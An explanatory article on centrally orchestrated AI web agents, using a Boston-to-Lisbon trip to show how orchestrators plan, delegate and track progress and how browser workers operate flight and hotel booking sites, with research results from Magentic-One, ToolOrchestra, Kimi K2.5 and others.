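# Centrally orchestrated web agents: how AI systems carry out tasks such as booking travel, and how they fail

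## What a centrally orchestrated web agent is

A centrally orchestrated web agent is an AI system in which one model coordinates other AI agents that operate websites and booking services. The coordinating model splits a user's request into parts, assigns them to the other agents, and combines their results. Booking a trip is the usual example, and a good one, because the traveller has to deal with several companies that do not share a system, all the purchases must fit one budget and one timetable, and the last step spends money. An error in a hotel booking can cost several hundred dollars, whereas one in a summary of hotels wastes a few minutes.

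### A trip to Lisbon

Suppose two people in Boston have to attend an event in Lisbon, and one of them asks an AI system to arrange flights and a three-night hotel stay for no more than $2,000 in total. The hotel must be refundable and near the venue, and the pair must arrive before a reception at 6 pm on Thursday. The system finds two flights, priced for both travellers, and two hotels, priced for the whole stay.

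| Option | Price | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Flight A | $1,350 | Lands Thursday morning |
| Flight B | $1,090 | Lands Thursday at 9 pm |
| Hotel X | $690 | Refundable |
| Hotel Y | $540 | Not refundable |

### The parts of the system

A centrally orchestrated web agent is built on a foundation model, a large model that is trained on broad data and can perform many tasks. Web agents use foundation models that can read text and images and choose actions. The same model can work out from a cancellation policy in Portuguese that Hotel Y gives no refunds, and then find Thursday in a screenshot of an airline's calendar, so developers don't have to write a separate program for each task.

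An agent is a foundation model that runs in a loop. It observes, chooses an action, observes the result and continues, whereas a foundation model on its own turns one input into one output and stops. For example, an agent looking for flights receives an image of the airline's search page and clicks on the departure field. It then receives an image of the page with that field open, types "Boston", and continues until the fares appear or it stops without finding them.

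Besides clicking, an agent can act by making a tool call, which is a structured request from a model to a program. For the Lisbon flights, the call might be `search_flights(from="BOS", to="LIS", adults=2)`. The model only writes that line. An ordinary program runs the search and returns a list of flights, which the model reads as its next observation.

The program at the other end often gets its data through an API (application programming interface), which is a way for programs, rather than people, to use a service. An airline's website might show Flight A as a coloured box with a button under it, while an API would deliver the same flight as labelled fields for the price, landing time and fare rules. Labelled fields are much easier for software to handle, but a small hotel may have no API that outsiders can use, so a travel agent of this kind needs to be able to use both APIs and websites.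 ChatGPT can use both. According to OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it may carry out a request through a connected app, a browser on a computer in the cloud, or the two together.

Everything the agent reads must fit in its context window, the limited amount of text and images a model can take into account at once. A hotel search can produce dozens of screenshots and several pages of conditions. If the software drops or shortens older material to make room, it may lose the word "refundable", which the user typed at the start. This is one reason to divide the work among several agents, since the hotel pages then take up no space in the context window of an agent that looks only for flights.

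The orchestrator is the agent that keeps track of the user's goal, divides the work, instructs the other agents and decides when the task is done. A worker agent carries out its assigned part and reports back. For the Lisbon trip, the orchestrator would keep track of the $2,000 limit and the time of the reception while one worker looked for flights and another for hotels. A browser agent is a worker that operates web pages by clicking, typing and scrolling.

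In a single-agent system, by contrast, one model does all the planning and acting in one loop. It would search for flights, then hotels, then add up the prices, perhaps making dozens of tool calls. Those calls do not make it an orchestrated system, because a tool such as a flight-search program just answers a query, while a worker agent receives a goal and decides which pages to open and when it has found enough. Users may be unable to tell which kind of system they are using, since both can have the same chat window.

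### The path of a request

In a centrally orchestrated system the Lisbon request would travel roughly as follows.

1. The user sends the request to the orchestrator, with the budget, the dates and the conditions.
2. The orchestrator divides the trip into flights and a hotel and writes an instruction for each worker, such as "find return flights for two from Boston to Lisbon, with the total price and the landing time".
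3. The workers search airline and hotel sites, by operating the pages or by calling an API where one exists.
4. Each worker reports to the orchestrator. One returns Flights A and B, the other Hotels X and Y.
5. The orchestrator compares the reports with the whole request. It can send a worker back for more, put a question to the user or propose a trip.
6. Once the user agrees, a worker returns to the sites to book and pay, and the confirmation numbers come back by the same route.

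The user deals only with the orchestrator, and each worker has only its instruction and what it finds. If the orchestrator leaves "refundable" out of the hotel instruction, the hotel worker has no basis for ruling out Hotel Y, which is useless to these travellers. Information can also be lost when the worker reports back. The orchestrator may see only the worker's account of the hotel's page, in which case its final decision cannot reflect any condition the worker omits.

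### Travel agents before foundation models

Computer scientists wanted software to book trips long before it was practical. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body for software agents, included personal travel assistance among the applications in its 1997 specifications. Travel came up again in work on the Semantic Web, a plan to add descriptions to the web that would let programs process the meaning of a page. *Semantic Web Services* (McIlraith, Son and Zeng, 2001) extended that plan from pages to services that do things, such as selling a ticket. Travel booking also became a standard example in research on web-service composition, which automatically combines several companies' services to reach one goal, because a trip could involve a flight, a hotel and a car from three different sellers.

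For this to work, an airline would have had to publish a formal description of its booking service, covering its inputs, its outputs, the conditions that had to hold beforehand and the effects of using it, including the charge to the customer's card. It would also have had to use the same vocabulary as hotels and travel software, so that "refundable" meant the same thing everywhere. A planning program could then match the output of one service to the input of the next and work out a valid sequence of bookings. But each company had to do the work of describing its own service, while the benefit depended on many others doing the same. It was easier to write a script for one particular site, although a redesign of the site could break the script.

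Foundation models removed the requirement because they can read the pages that companies already make for people. A hotel does not have to define "refundable" in a shared vocabulary if the model can read "free cancellation until Tuesday" and infer that the booking is refundable until then. However, a planner that worked from formal descriptions could prove that its sequence of bookings fitted together, provided the descriptions were true. A model that reads web pages cannot prove this, because the agent, rather than the website, now has to work out what the terms mean, and it may get them wrong.

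### From trip planners to Operator

The first travel products to use the new language models let people discuss trips by chat but left the booking to them. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, which let the model query outside services through their APIs. Expedia and Kayak were among the first partners. Booking.com followed in June with a chat-based planner meant to help some of its American customers start planning trips. According to the company's press release, *Booking.com Launches New AI Trip Planner to Enhance Travel Planning Experience* (2023), the planner combined Booking.com's existing recommendation models with language-model technology from OpenAI.

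AI systems that could operate websites themselves took longer to arrive. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", which let its model Claude look at screenshots, move a cursor and type. Microsoft introduced Magentic-One, a research system with an orchestrator and four worker agents, the next month. In December Google showed Project Mariner, a prototype that acted inside the Chrome browser. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator to US subscribers of its most expensive plan. Operator used its own browser on OpenAI's computers, and users could give it a task on a website and watch it work.

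Operator did not last long as a separate product. In July 2025, OpenAI built its core functions into a successor, ChatGPT agent, according to the release notes *ChatGPT agent* (2025). The merger was meant to combine the abilities of separate tools. Operator could not analyse data, and OpenAI's research tool could not interact with websites, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*. The successor could choose among a visual browser, a text browser, a command line and direct API access. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent too, and its current help page, *ChatGPT agent*, directs users to ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer tasks.

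Permissions have widened. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* ruled out signing in to websites and completing payments, so the browser could find flights for given dates but not buy them. The current version allows the browser to work on supported sites where the user signs in, and the browser pauses when the task needs the user's input or confirmation.

### What is on offer in late 2026

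The companies that now sell or test booking agents describe what these products do in far more detail than how they work inside.

OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe them as always-on agents that keep working between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. OpenAI advertises travel arrangements as one of the tasks dots can handle, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Each dot runs on the model GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer and browser, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). When a dot starts research unprompted, it is limited to read-only tools, which cannot send messages or control a browser. Any purchase needs the user's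 approval. Dots were first available on the more expensive plans, and OpenAI extended them to ChatGPT Plus worldwide on 2 December, according to its announcement *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

The release note for dots mentions neither an orchestrator nor worker agents. OpenAI does disclose a similar design for a different product, GPT-6 Pro. Since 16 October, GPT-6 Pro has offered several agents that work on parts of a task in parallel, and the user can open each finished part to see what the agent did. This does not establish that dots works the same way, even though both are OpenAI products that carry the ChatGPT name.

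Meta had announced its own personal agent, Muse, three weeks before dots. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists booking travel among its tasks, along with sending email and negotiating on the user's behalf. Muse runs on a separate virtual machine, in effect a private computer in Meta's cloud, where it can open a browser and fill out forms. The user can also connect apps and limit what Muse does in them, for example by letting it read email but not send any. To pay for things, Muse can use a service that generates a one-time card number, which keeps the real card details hidden. TechSpot reported that Amazon has blocked Muse's attempts to shop there.

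Muse comes with a second agent, Sentinel, whose documented job is to control access. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). An orchestrator would divide up the Lisbon trip and assign the parts, and Meta's announcement describes no agent that does this. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* reported that Meta modelled Muse on the open-source agent OpenClaw, but we can infer little from that about how Muse divides a task, or whether it does so at all.

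Lola, which launched on the same day as dots, specialises in leisure and travel. Dent (2026) reports in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* that it can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. According to the travel news service Skift, Booking.com's parent company, Booking Holdings, backs the venture, and Steve Hafner and Paul English, founders of the travel search site Kayak, lead it. Before the launch, Lola's website promised "insider access" to leading travel brands. This suggests arrangements with suppliers, but does not establish whether Lola reaches them through APIs, web pages or both. No orchestrator design for Lola is publicly known.

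Google is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 it confirmed a limited US test of hotel booking by an AI agent (Corry, 2026, *Google confirms Agentic hotel booking testing as Booking Holdings consolidates B2B units*). Glenn Fogel, Booking Holdings' chief executive, said that the test covered "a small percentage of their traffic" and that his company was among the first partners. Google linked the test to a tool for booking flights and hotels that it had planned the previous November, so the eventual product could in principle handle both halves of the Lisbon trip. Google declined to give more details, so it is unclear how the tool reaches hotels outside Booking's brands or whether an orchestrator directs it.

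## How the orchestrator plans, delegates and tracks progress

Little is known about how commercial products work internally, so the clearest view of an orchestrator comes from research. Microsoft's Magentic-One is open source, and many later designs resemble it. Some reuse its control loop directly, as *GeoFaham* (2026) does in a system that analyses geographic data for disaster response.

Magentic-One's four workers are a browser agent, an agent that reads files, an agent that writes code, and a terminal that runs the code. The orchestrator cannot click on anything itself, so it sends the browser agent an instruction in ordinary language. The browser agent carries out one action, such as a click or a web search, then returns a screenshot and a written description of the page. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) likens this to telephone support, where the person who knows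 what to do cannot touch the computer. The orchestrator has few options to choose from because it picks a worker and leaves the choice between clicking, scrolling and typing to the browser agent.

### Two loops and two ledgers

The orchestrator keeps two written records, called ledgers. In an outer loop, it maintains the task ledger, which holds the facts and the plan. In an inner loop, it maintains the progress ledger, which holds its assessment of the latest step and its choice of the next one.

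Before planning, the orchestrator sorts the information relevant to a request under four headings. For the Lisbon trip, the task ledger might begin like this.

| Heading | Entries |
|---|---|
| Given facts | Two travellers from Boston; three nights; $2,000 in total; arrival before 6 pm on Thursday; refundable hotel near the venue |
| Facts to look up | Fares, landing times, hotel prices, cancellation terms |
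| Facts to derive | Total price of each combination of flight and hotel |
| Guesses | Overnight flights from Boston probably land in the morning |

Guesses get their own heading because some of what a foundation model learned in training is wrong or out of date. Information labeled "guess" can still help a worker that is stuck, and the system is less likely to treat it as verified.

The orchestrator then reads a description of each worker and writes a plan in ordinary language, assigning a worker to each step. The plan is a hint that neither the orchestrator nor the workers have to follow exactly.

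In the inner loop, the orchestrator answers five questions at every turn:

1. Is the task done?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is the team making progress?
4. Which worker should act next?
5. What instruction should that worker receive?

If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, the orchestrator adds one to a stall counter. Fourney and colleagues set the threshold at 2. Once the counter passes it, the orchestrator leaves the inner loop, reflects on what went wrong and what it has learned, updates the task ledger and revises the plan. All the workers then clear their contexts and start afresh. In pseudocode:

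```
write the task ledger: given facts, facts to look up,
    facts to derive, guesses
write a plan
repeat until time or attempts run out:
    clear every worker's context
    stalls = 0
    while stalls <= 2:
        answer the five questions
        if the task is done: return the final answer
        if the team is looping or not progressing: stalls = stalls + 1
        if stalls <= 2: send the instruction to the chosen worker
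    reflect on what went wrong
    update the task ledger and the plan
return the best guess
```

The last line makes sense for the question-answering tests Microsoft used to try the system, where a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank one. It would be a bad rule for buying plane tickets. A booking system that runs out of time should report what it has found without buying anything.

### A stall on the way to Lisbon

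Suppose the orchestrator directs a flight worker and a hotel worker, and each can attempt a whole search in one turn. Magentic-One's own browser agent would need a turn for every click. The example below gives the stall counter's value after the orchestrator has answered the five questions.

| Turn | Stall counter | Instruction | Worker's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Flight worker: find return flights for two, with total price and landing time | Flights A and B |
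| 2 | 0 | Hotel worker: find refundable hotels near the venue for three nights | The search page reloads with the dates blank |
| 3 | 1 | Hotel worker: enter the dates again | Dates blank again |
| 4 | 2 | Hotel worker: choose the dates from the pop-up calendar | Dates blank again |
| 5 | 3 | None; the orchestrator reflects and replans | None |
| 6 | 0 | Hotel worker: search on a different booking site | Hotels X and Y |

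At turn 5 the orchestrator might note in the task ledger that this site's form loses the dates, and change one step of the plan. After the reset, the hotel worker begins turn 6 with no memory of its three failed attempts. The reset removes clutter, but also any useful information that only a worker had. Unless the orchestrator has copied the prices and landing times of flights A and B into the ledger, the flight worker has to search again, and the fares may have changed.

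A stall counter catches some failures much better than others because it relies on a model to judge whether the team is making progress. The model can easily recognise three blank date fields in a row as a stall. But if the worker searching for hotels returned a new list of unsuitable ones every turn, the model could mistake this for progress for a long time.

The orchestrator could also wrongly conclude at turn 7 that the task is done, because the workers have finished every step of the plan. Flight A and Hotel X are the only pair that meets the conditions on arrival and refunds, but together they cost $2,040, which is more than the user allowed. The orchestrator will detect this only if it checks the results against the user's request as well as its own plan.

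### How much the ledgers contribute

To measure how much the full orchestrator contributes, Fourney and colleagues replaced it with a simple one that only picks which agent speaks next, a test known as an ablation. They used the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The set has 165 questions, each with a single checkable answer, and many require web searches, files or calculation. Performance fell by 31% with the simple orchestrator. This must be a relative figure, since the complete system with the same model, GPT-4o, answered only about a third of the questions in GAIA's separate test set.

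Removing any one of the workers reduced performance by 21% to 39%, so the orchestrator's bookkeeping contributed about as much as a worker. However, the simple orchestrator had no ledgers, plan or loop detection, and it gave the workers no explicit instructions. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these omissions, and the missing instructions may have caused most of the drop. GPT-4o is also more than two years old, and a stronger model may keep track of a task with less help.

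### What later systems changed

Magentic-One performed better relative to competing systems on hard tasks than on easy ones. Fourney and colleagues suspect that the orchestration adds a fixed overhead, which helps on tasks with many steps but only creates more chances for error on tasks with few.

*Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the firm H Company in which the orchestrator is optional. A simple task goes straight to the navigator, an agent that operates the screen. Looking up Hotel X's check-in time would be one such task. For a complex task, the system brings in an orchestrator, which has four possible actions: create a plan, replan, delegate and answer. The navigator works through a whole subtask before it reports back, so the orchestrator doesn't have to approve each click.

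Surfer 2 also adds a validator, a model that examines the navigator's actions, its proposed answer and the most recent screenshots, and judges whether the subtask has succeeded. If the navigator reports that Hotel X is refundable, the validator can look for the words "free cancellation" on the screen. This is better than trusting a worker's summary, although the validator can also misread a page. It sees only the last few screenshots, so it has to rely on the navigator's record of earlier pages.

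In *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (Mostafa and Saha, 2026), the orchestrator is mainly a dispatcher. It uses fixed rules to check each request for action verbs, brand names and dates, then sends it either to a search worker that only fetches pages or to a worker with a browser. A separate planner evaluates the browser worker's progress every four steps and whenever the worker signals that it may have finished. Only the planner can declare a browser task done. These periodic checks need fewer model calls than answering five questions before every action, but a worker that has selected the wrong Thursday can continue for several steps before the planner checks its progress.

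SuperBrowser's ledger is deliberately small. It keeps the goal, the plan, the last three actions, facts, checkpoints and a list of dead ends, while the software discards old screenshots. Each dead end is listed with its web address and the cause of the failure. In the Lisbon example, the hotel site's broken form would go on this list the first time it failed, whereas Magentic-One would add the failure to its task ledger only after the stall counter reached its limit.

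*AgentOrchestra* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives its central planner a larger set of sub-agents, including ones for research, browsing, analysis and report writing. Each has its own tools, so the planner never has to choose from one long list. Another sub-agent writes new tools when the existing ones don't fit the job. It produced more than 50 during the evaluation, and later tasks reused 30% of them. For the Lisbon trip, it might write a small program that calculates the total price of every combination of flight and hotel.

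The AgentOrchestra team added the sub-agents one at a time and measured the score on GAIA's test set after each addition.

| Agents in the system | GAIA test score |
|---|---|
| Planner alone | 36.5% |
| Researcher added | 57.1% |
| Browser agent added | 72.8% |
| Analyser added | 79.1% |
| Tool generator added | 89.0% |

These gains depend partly on the order in which the agents are added, because a later agent can only help with questions that the earlier ones still get wrong. The planner is present in every row, so the table measures what the workers add and cannot replace Microsoft's ablation as evidence about the orchestrator.

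Several systems from 2026 focus on replanning. GeoFaham replans when software detects events such as repeated tool errors, empty outputs or missing files, so it relies less on a model's judgment of progress. The orchestrator in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) decides whether the plan needs to change and, separately, whether the job needs different agents. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) argues against waiting for a sub-agent to finish before changing its instructions, because this delays the correction and throws away the sub-agent's unfinished work.

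When the orchestrator revises a plan, it must also decide what to keep. In *Kaer* (2026), it keeps completed subtasks and their outputs and replaces only the pending ones. *PANDA* (2026) treats a plan as a graph in which each subtask depends on earlier ones, so the system can replace a failed agent without restarting everything. The system can also copy the plan and its current state to another agent in case the orchestrator crashes. In the stall above, either method would leave the flight search alone and repair the hotel search. This is the right fix if a hotel site is broken, but not if the hotel search fails because the chosen flight has used up too much of the budget. In that case, the system needs to change the flight, but it has already marked that subtask as complete.

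### Rules, models and programs

All these systems let a model decide much of what happens next. Developers can instead fix the sequence of steps in advance, or have a model write the whole plan as a program.

In a fixed workflow, people list the possible states of a task and write a rule for each. A travel company might require its agents to search for flights, search for hotels, add the prices, ask the customer and then pay, in that order. Such a system is easy to test, and no model can skip asking the customer. But it can fail when a task reaches a state that nobody listed. *Beyond Rule-Based Workflows* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OWL, a system in which a model breaks up the task but fixed rules route the parts. A web agent had to find the birth dates of all the American winners of the television show *Survivor*. It found only some of them but marked the subtask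 as successful. The rules recognised only success and failure, so the later steps went ahead with incomplete data and produced a wrong answer. A hotel worker that finds the prices but not the cancellation terms could cause the same problem.

Ren and colleagues compared OWL with their own system, in which an orchestrator sends messages to the workers without predefined routes. Both systems used the same models and nearly the same roles on GAIA's 165 validation questions. With a strong model in every role, both scored 64.24%. With a weaker model for the workers, OWL fell to 55.15% and the message-based system to 63.64%. The gap is 14 questions, and several of the researchers work for Coral Protocol, whose messaging tools their system uses. The pattern is still plausible, because weak workers return more half-finished results, which a fixed set of rules is least likely to cover.

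An agent that picks one action at a time leaves its future actions unspecified until it sees each page, according to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), so nobody can inspect them beforehand. But choosing actions one at a time helps when pages change. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) recommends step-by-step control for sites that are dynamic or only partly visible, and a full plan in advance for highly structured ones. A step-by-step agent may get distracted by menus and promotional pop-ups. An agent with a complete plan ignores them, but once it strays from the plan it struggles to recover and often repeats actions until it hits a limit. Airline sites are hard to classify this way, because the booking form is rigid while the fares and the offers of seats and insurance keep changing.

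A compromise is to plan the subtasks but not the individual clicks. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), a study of plan formats for web agents, found that such high-level guidance was important for combining structure with adaptability. Magentic-One's plan is similar, since its steps are loosely worded.

A plan can also be an executable program. Given suitable search tools, a model could write the following for the Lisbon trip.

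```
flights = search_flights("BOS", "LIS", adults=2)
hotels = search_hotels("Lisbon", nights=3, near=venue)
trips = [(f, h) for f in flights for h in hotels
         if f.lands < thursday_6pm and h.refundable
         and f.price + h.price <= 2000]
```

This program applies every condition to every combination, however many there are. With Flights A and B and Hotels X and Y, it returns an empty list. That result is correct but not very helpful, because the travellers would probably like to know that one combination is only $40 over budget. A model given the same options could detect this and send the travellers a question about it.

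In *ActionEngine* (2026), a model writes a complete program in a single call, using a map of the application's screens and the actions available on each. The software runs the program one block at a time. If a block fails, another part of the agent observes and acts step by step until it has fixed the code, changed the plan or corrected the map. This approach saves model calls as long as the site behaves as expected, but the repair starts only after an error. If a hotel site switched from showing the price of a stay to showing the price per night, the program might run without an error and compute the wrong total.

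### Training an orchestrator to delegate

Magentic-One and Surfer 2 use written instructions to tell existing models how to coordinate. Models given such instructions do not necessarily delegate well. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5, when told to orchestrate, passed most of its work to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while the small model Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines, GPT-5 scored 35.1% with basic tools such as web search, but only 21.2% when it could also call other models.

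Su and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, therefore used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B as an orchestrator. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each trajectory (the full sequence of observations and actions on one task), and training makes the decisions in high-scoring trajectories more likely. The orchestrator called its workers, which were other models and ordinary tools, through a common interface.

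The reward depends on whether the attempt solved the task, what it cost, how long it took, and how well its choice of tools matched the user's preferences. The software rescales each quantity to between 0 and 1 across a batch of attempts, with the cheapest and fastest attempts scoring highest. It then weights the quantities by the user's priorities and adds them up. A failed attempt gets a total reward of zero.

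Suppose that three attempts at a task cost 30, 10 and 2 cents, that only the first two succeed, and that the user cares equally about success and cost and about nothing else. The 30-cent success earns 1 for succeeding and 0 for cost. The 10-cent success earns 1 plus about 0.71. The 2-cent failure earns nothing. The training algorithm, known as group relative policy optimization, then compares each attempt with the group:

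```
advantage = (reward - average reward of the group)
            / standard deviation of the group's rewards
```

The average reward is about 0.90, so training strongly favours the cheap success, slightly favours the expensive one and discourages the failure.

The fairest test of the training is to compare the model before and after it, with access to the same tools and other models in both cases.

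| Orchestrator | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES (factual reasoning) | τ²-Bench (function calls) | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents | 18.3 minutes |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents | 8.2 minutes |

Accuracy rose by six to eight points while the cost fell by two-thirds. The trained model also beat GPT-5 with basic tools on all three benchmarks, although the τ²-Bench result depends on which GPT-5 score is used. Su and colleagues measured 77.7% for GPT-5 but could not reproduce the previously reported 84.2%, which is higher than their system's score.

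Some of the training tasks are a reasonable model for bookings. Su and colleagues had a language model invent the databases, tools and user requests for these tasks. The orchestrator solves a task only if it leaves the database in the right state, changes the right entries and gives the user the information they need. A developer could train an orchestrator on simulated hotel reservations in the same way, without paying for any rooms.

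In *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator that runs many sub-agents at once. It trained only the orchestrator and left the sub-agents unchanged, because it is hard to tell from a final result which agent deserves the credit. A trip can turn out well even if the sub-agent that chose the hotel did poor work, or badly because of one mistake in the flight search. Since the sub-agents stay fixed, the orchestrator can learn to treat their reports as part of its environment.

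The reward has three parts:

```
reward = λ1 × (reward for creating sub-agents)
       + λ2 × (share of sub-agents that finish their subtasks)
       + quality of the final result
```

The first extra term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because without it the orchestrator tends to learn to do everything itself. That reward alone can lead it to create many sub-agents that have nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards it only for subtasks that sub-agents complete. The weights λ1 and λ2 shrink to zero during training, so by the end the orchestrator is rewarded only for the quality of the result.

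The Kimi Team also set the orchestrator's limit in "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest worker in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step to start a 12-step flight search and a 20-step hotel search in parallel, the total is 21, compared with 33 if the searches ran one after the other. Adding a third worker would reduce the total only if it shortened the hotel search.

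With the swarm of sub-agents, Kimi K2.5 scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, against 60.6% for the same model working alone. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many items from many sources, its score rose from 72.7% to 79.0%, and it reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster. These figures compare a trained orchestrator and its sub-agents with a single agent, so they do not show how much of the gain an untrained orchestrator with the same sub-agents would have achieved.

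Tests in *SwarmBench* (2026) suggest that the training did not fully solve the problem of making parallel work useful. Of the models tested as orchestrators, Kimi K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Time savings depended on whether the orchestrator avoided repeated work and unnecessary waiting.

Other groups have varied the reward and what the orchestrator controls. *E³-Orch* (2026) also trains only the orchestrator, and compares alternative decisions by branching from the same point in a task. Its reward covers performance, cost and whether the plans are complete enough to execute. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) adds points for correct formatting and for running work in parallel. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator creates each sub-agent as needed and learns to trade performance against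 cost. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to divide a problem and decide which agents communicate with each other. Ren and colleagues object that designs like the Conductor typically fix this structure before work begins, so they adapt poorly to unexpected events.

It's unclear how much commercial products rely on such training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 works and identifies Kimi as the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic describe parallel agents in their coding products, Codex and Claude Code, but the public material Zhang examined doesn't show whether the companies train their models to coordinate those agents.

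Zhang divides orchestration into five decisions: when to create a sub-agent, which agent to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. As of May 2026, none of the surveyed works had a reinforcement learning method explicitly aimed at deciding when to stop. This gap is important for a travel agent, which may stop too early and settle for Hotel Y without having found a refundable room, or keep comparing hotels while the last seats on Flight A sell out.

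## How worker agents operate websites and booking interfaces

A worker agent has to turn an instruction such as "find return flights for two from Boston to Lisbon" into clicks on an airline's website or requests to its API. If it misses a click, the search can stay set to one passenger, and the orchestrator then plans the trip around half the real fare.

### What a browser agent perceives

A browser agent can receive a web page in three forms. A screenshot shows the page as a person would see it. The document object model (DOM), the browser's in-memory version of the page's code, contains every element, including hidden ones. The accessibility tree is a shorter version that browsers produce for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. The departure field might appear in this tree as `[42] textbox "From"`.

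The agent must then match an intended action, such as "open the departure field", to one element on the page, a step called grounding. With an accessibility tree, the model gives an element's number, such as 42, and the software clicks that element. With only a screenshot, the model must give coordinates, such as 310 pixels across and 225 down. Set-of-marks combines the two by printing a number on each clickable element in the screenshot.

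Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fara-7B* that accessibility trees are often incomplete or full of hidden elements that do nothing, so their Microsoft model uses only screenshots and simple details such as the page's address. But a model that is weak at judging positions does much worse without the tree. In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models the same 2,910 short tasks on calendars, menus, sliders and other page controls, and varied what the models received. GPT-5 mini passed 83.1% with a screenshot and an accessibility tree, but 48.9% with the screenshot alone. The stronger GPT-5.4 did slightly better without the tree, at 83.8% against 81.5%. Airline pages, however, are usually cluttered with offers of seats, insurance and cars, and on moderately cluttered pages GPT-5.4 did better with the tree, at 82.3% against 72.6%.

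A click can also miss when the model has located the target correctly. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent whose clicks all landed at three-quarters of the intended coordinates. The service that ran the model shrank each screenshot before passing it to the model, but the agent's software treated the model's coordinates as positions on the full-size page. If a button was 1,200 pixels from the left edge of the page, the model correctly located it at 900 in the smaller image, and the software clicked at 900 on the full-size page. A version that fixed this and some other faults completed 20 of 24 practice tasks, up from 8.

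Worker agents usually have a small set of actions. Fara-7B can click, type, press keys, scroll, move the mouse, wait, go back, open an address, search the web and end the task. It can also memorise a fact, which is useful because it keeps only its three latest screenshots and would otherwise lose a fare from ten pages earlier. It cannot drag, so it cannot operate some of the sliders that travel sites use to filter flights.

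### One flight search, step by step

Suppose the flight worker has opened an airline's search page. The travellers must land in Lisbon before 6 pm on Thursday and fly home on Sunday.

The worker starts by clicking the origin field and typing "Boston", and should then choose "Boston (BOS)" from the drop-down list. The usual error is to type the name and move on, which leaves text in the field but no airport selected. The worker may also click slightly outside the field, so that the text goes into a different field or nowhere. In 15 of the 70 tasks that Han used for development, the model entered the same text more than once. Han replaced the separate click and typing actions with one that finds the field, clears it, types the text and reads back its contents. If the result is "Boston" without an airport code, the worker should open the list again.

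The worker also has to interpret the date, because the user gave an arrival day and the date picker requires a departure day. Flight A flies overnight, so the worker has to choose Wednesday. If it chooses Thursday, the overnight flights will land on Friday, after the reception. The worker can detect this mistake by comparing the landing date in the results with the one in its instruction.

Operating the calendar is also hard. In a trace from *Avenir-Web* (2026), an agent on the American booking site recreation.gov clicked the date field, then the calendar icon inside it, and then the 31st. Many calendars need a further click on "Done". In the tests by Guan and colleagues, six models passed an average of 76.2% of date and time tasks with the accessibility tree and 59.4% with screenshots alone. Across all types of control, the agent left out a final confirmation in 11.6% of failed attempts,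 and in another 19.9% a menu, selection or editing mode disappeared before the agent had saved its choice. The worker should therefore check the dates in the summary above the search results, which shows what the site searched for, rather than in the calendar.

Some sites use the browser's built-in dropdown menu for the passenger count. The browser draws the list of options outside the page, so it never appears in the agent's screenshot. In one of Han's tasks, the model clicked the same dropdown nine times and gave up. Han added an action that sets the option directly and returns the available options if that fails. If the count stayed at one passenger and the worker didn't notice, Flight A would appear to cost $675, and the trip with Hotel X would appear to cost $1,365 instead of $2,040. The worker should look for "2 adults" in the search summary and check whether the price is per person,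 since some sites show per-person prices regardless of the number of travellers.

If the worker then sorts by price, Flight B goes to the top, although it lands three hours after the reception starts. The typical mistake is to report the first row without checking the other conditions. The worker could instead filter by arrival time, but this often means dragging a slider. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 17 tasks that involved sliders or drawing a signature, and the agents passed only 12.4% of them. In 72% of the failures, the agent had reached the right control, then failed during the gesture or just after it. An agent plans the whole movement from one screenshot and sees the resulting value only when it lets go. It can then check that value and correct it with the arrow keys, or it can ignore the slider and read the landing time in each row.

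The fare conditions come last, and they may appear only when the agent hovers over a small icon or clicks "Details". An agent that never opens them may assume they match what airlines usually allow. For example, it might report that Flight A includes a checked bag when the cheapest fare does not. The best protection is to require the worker to report the fare's name and the exact wording of its conditions, along with the screenshot they came from. Another model can then check the report against the screenshot.

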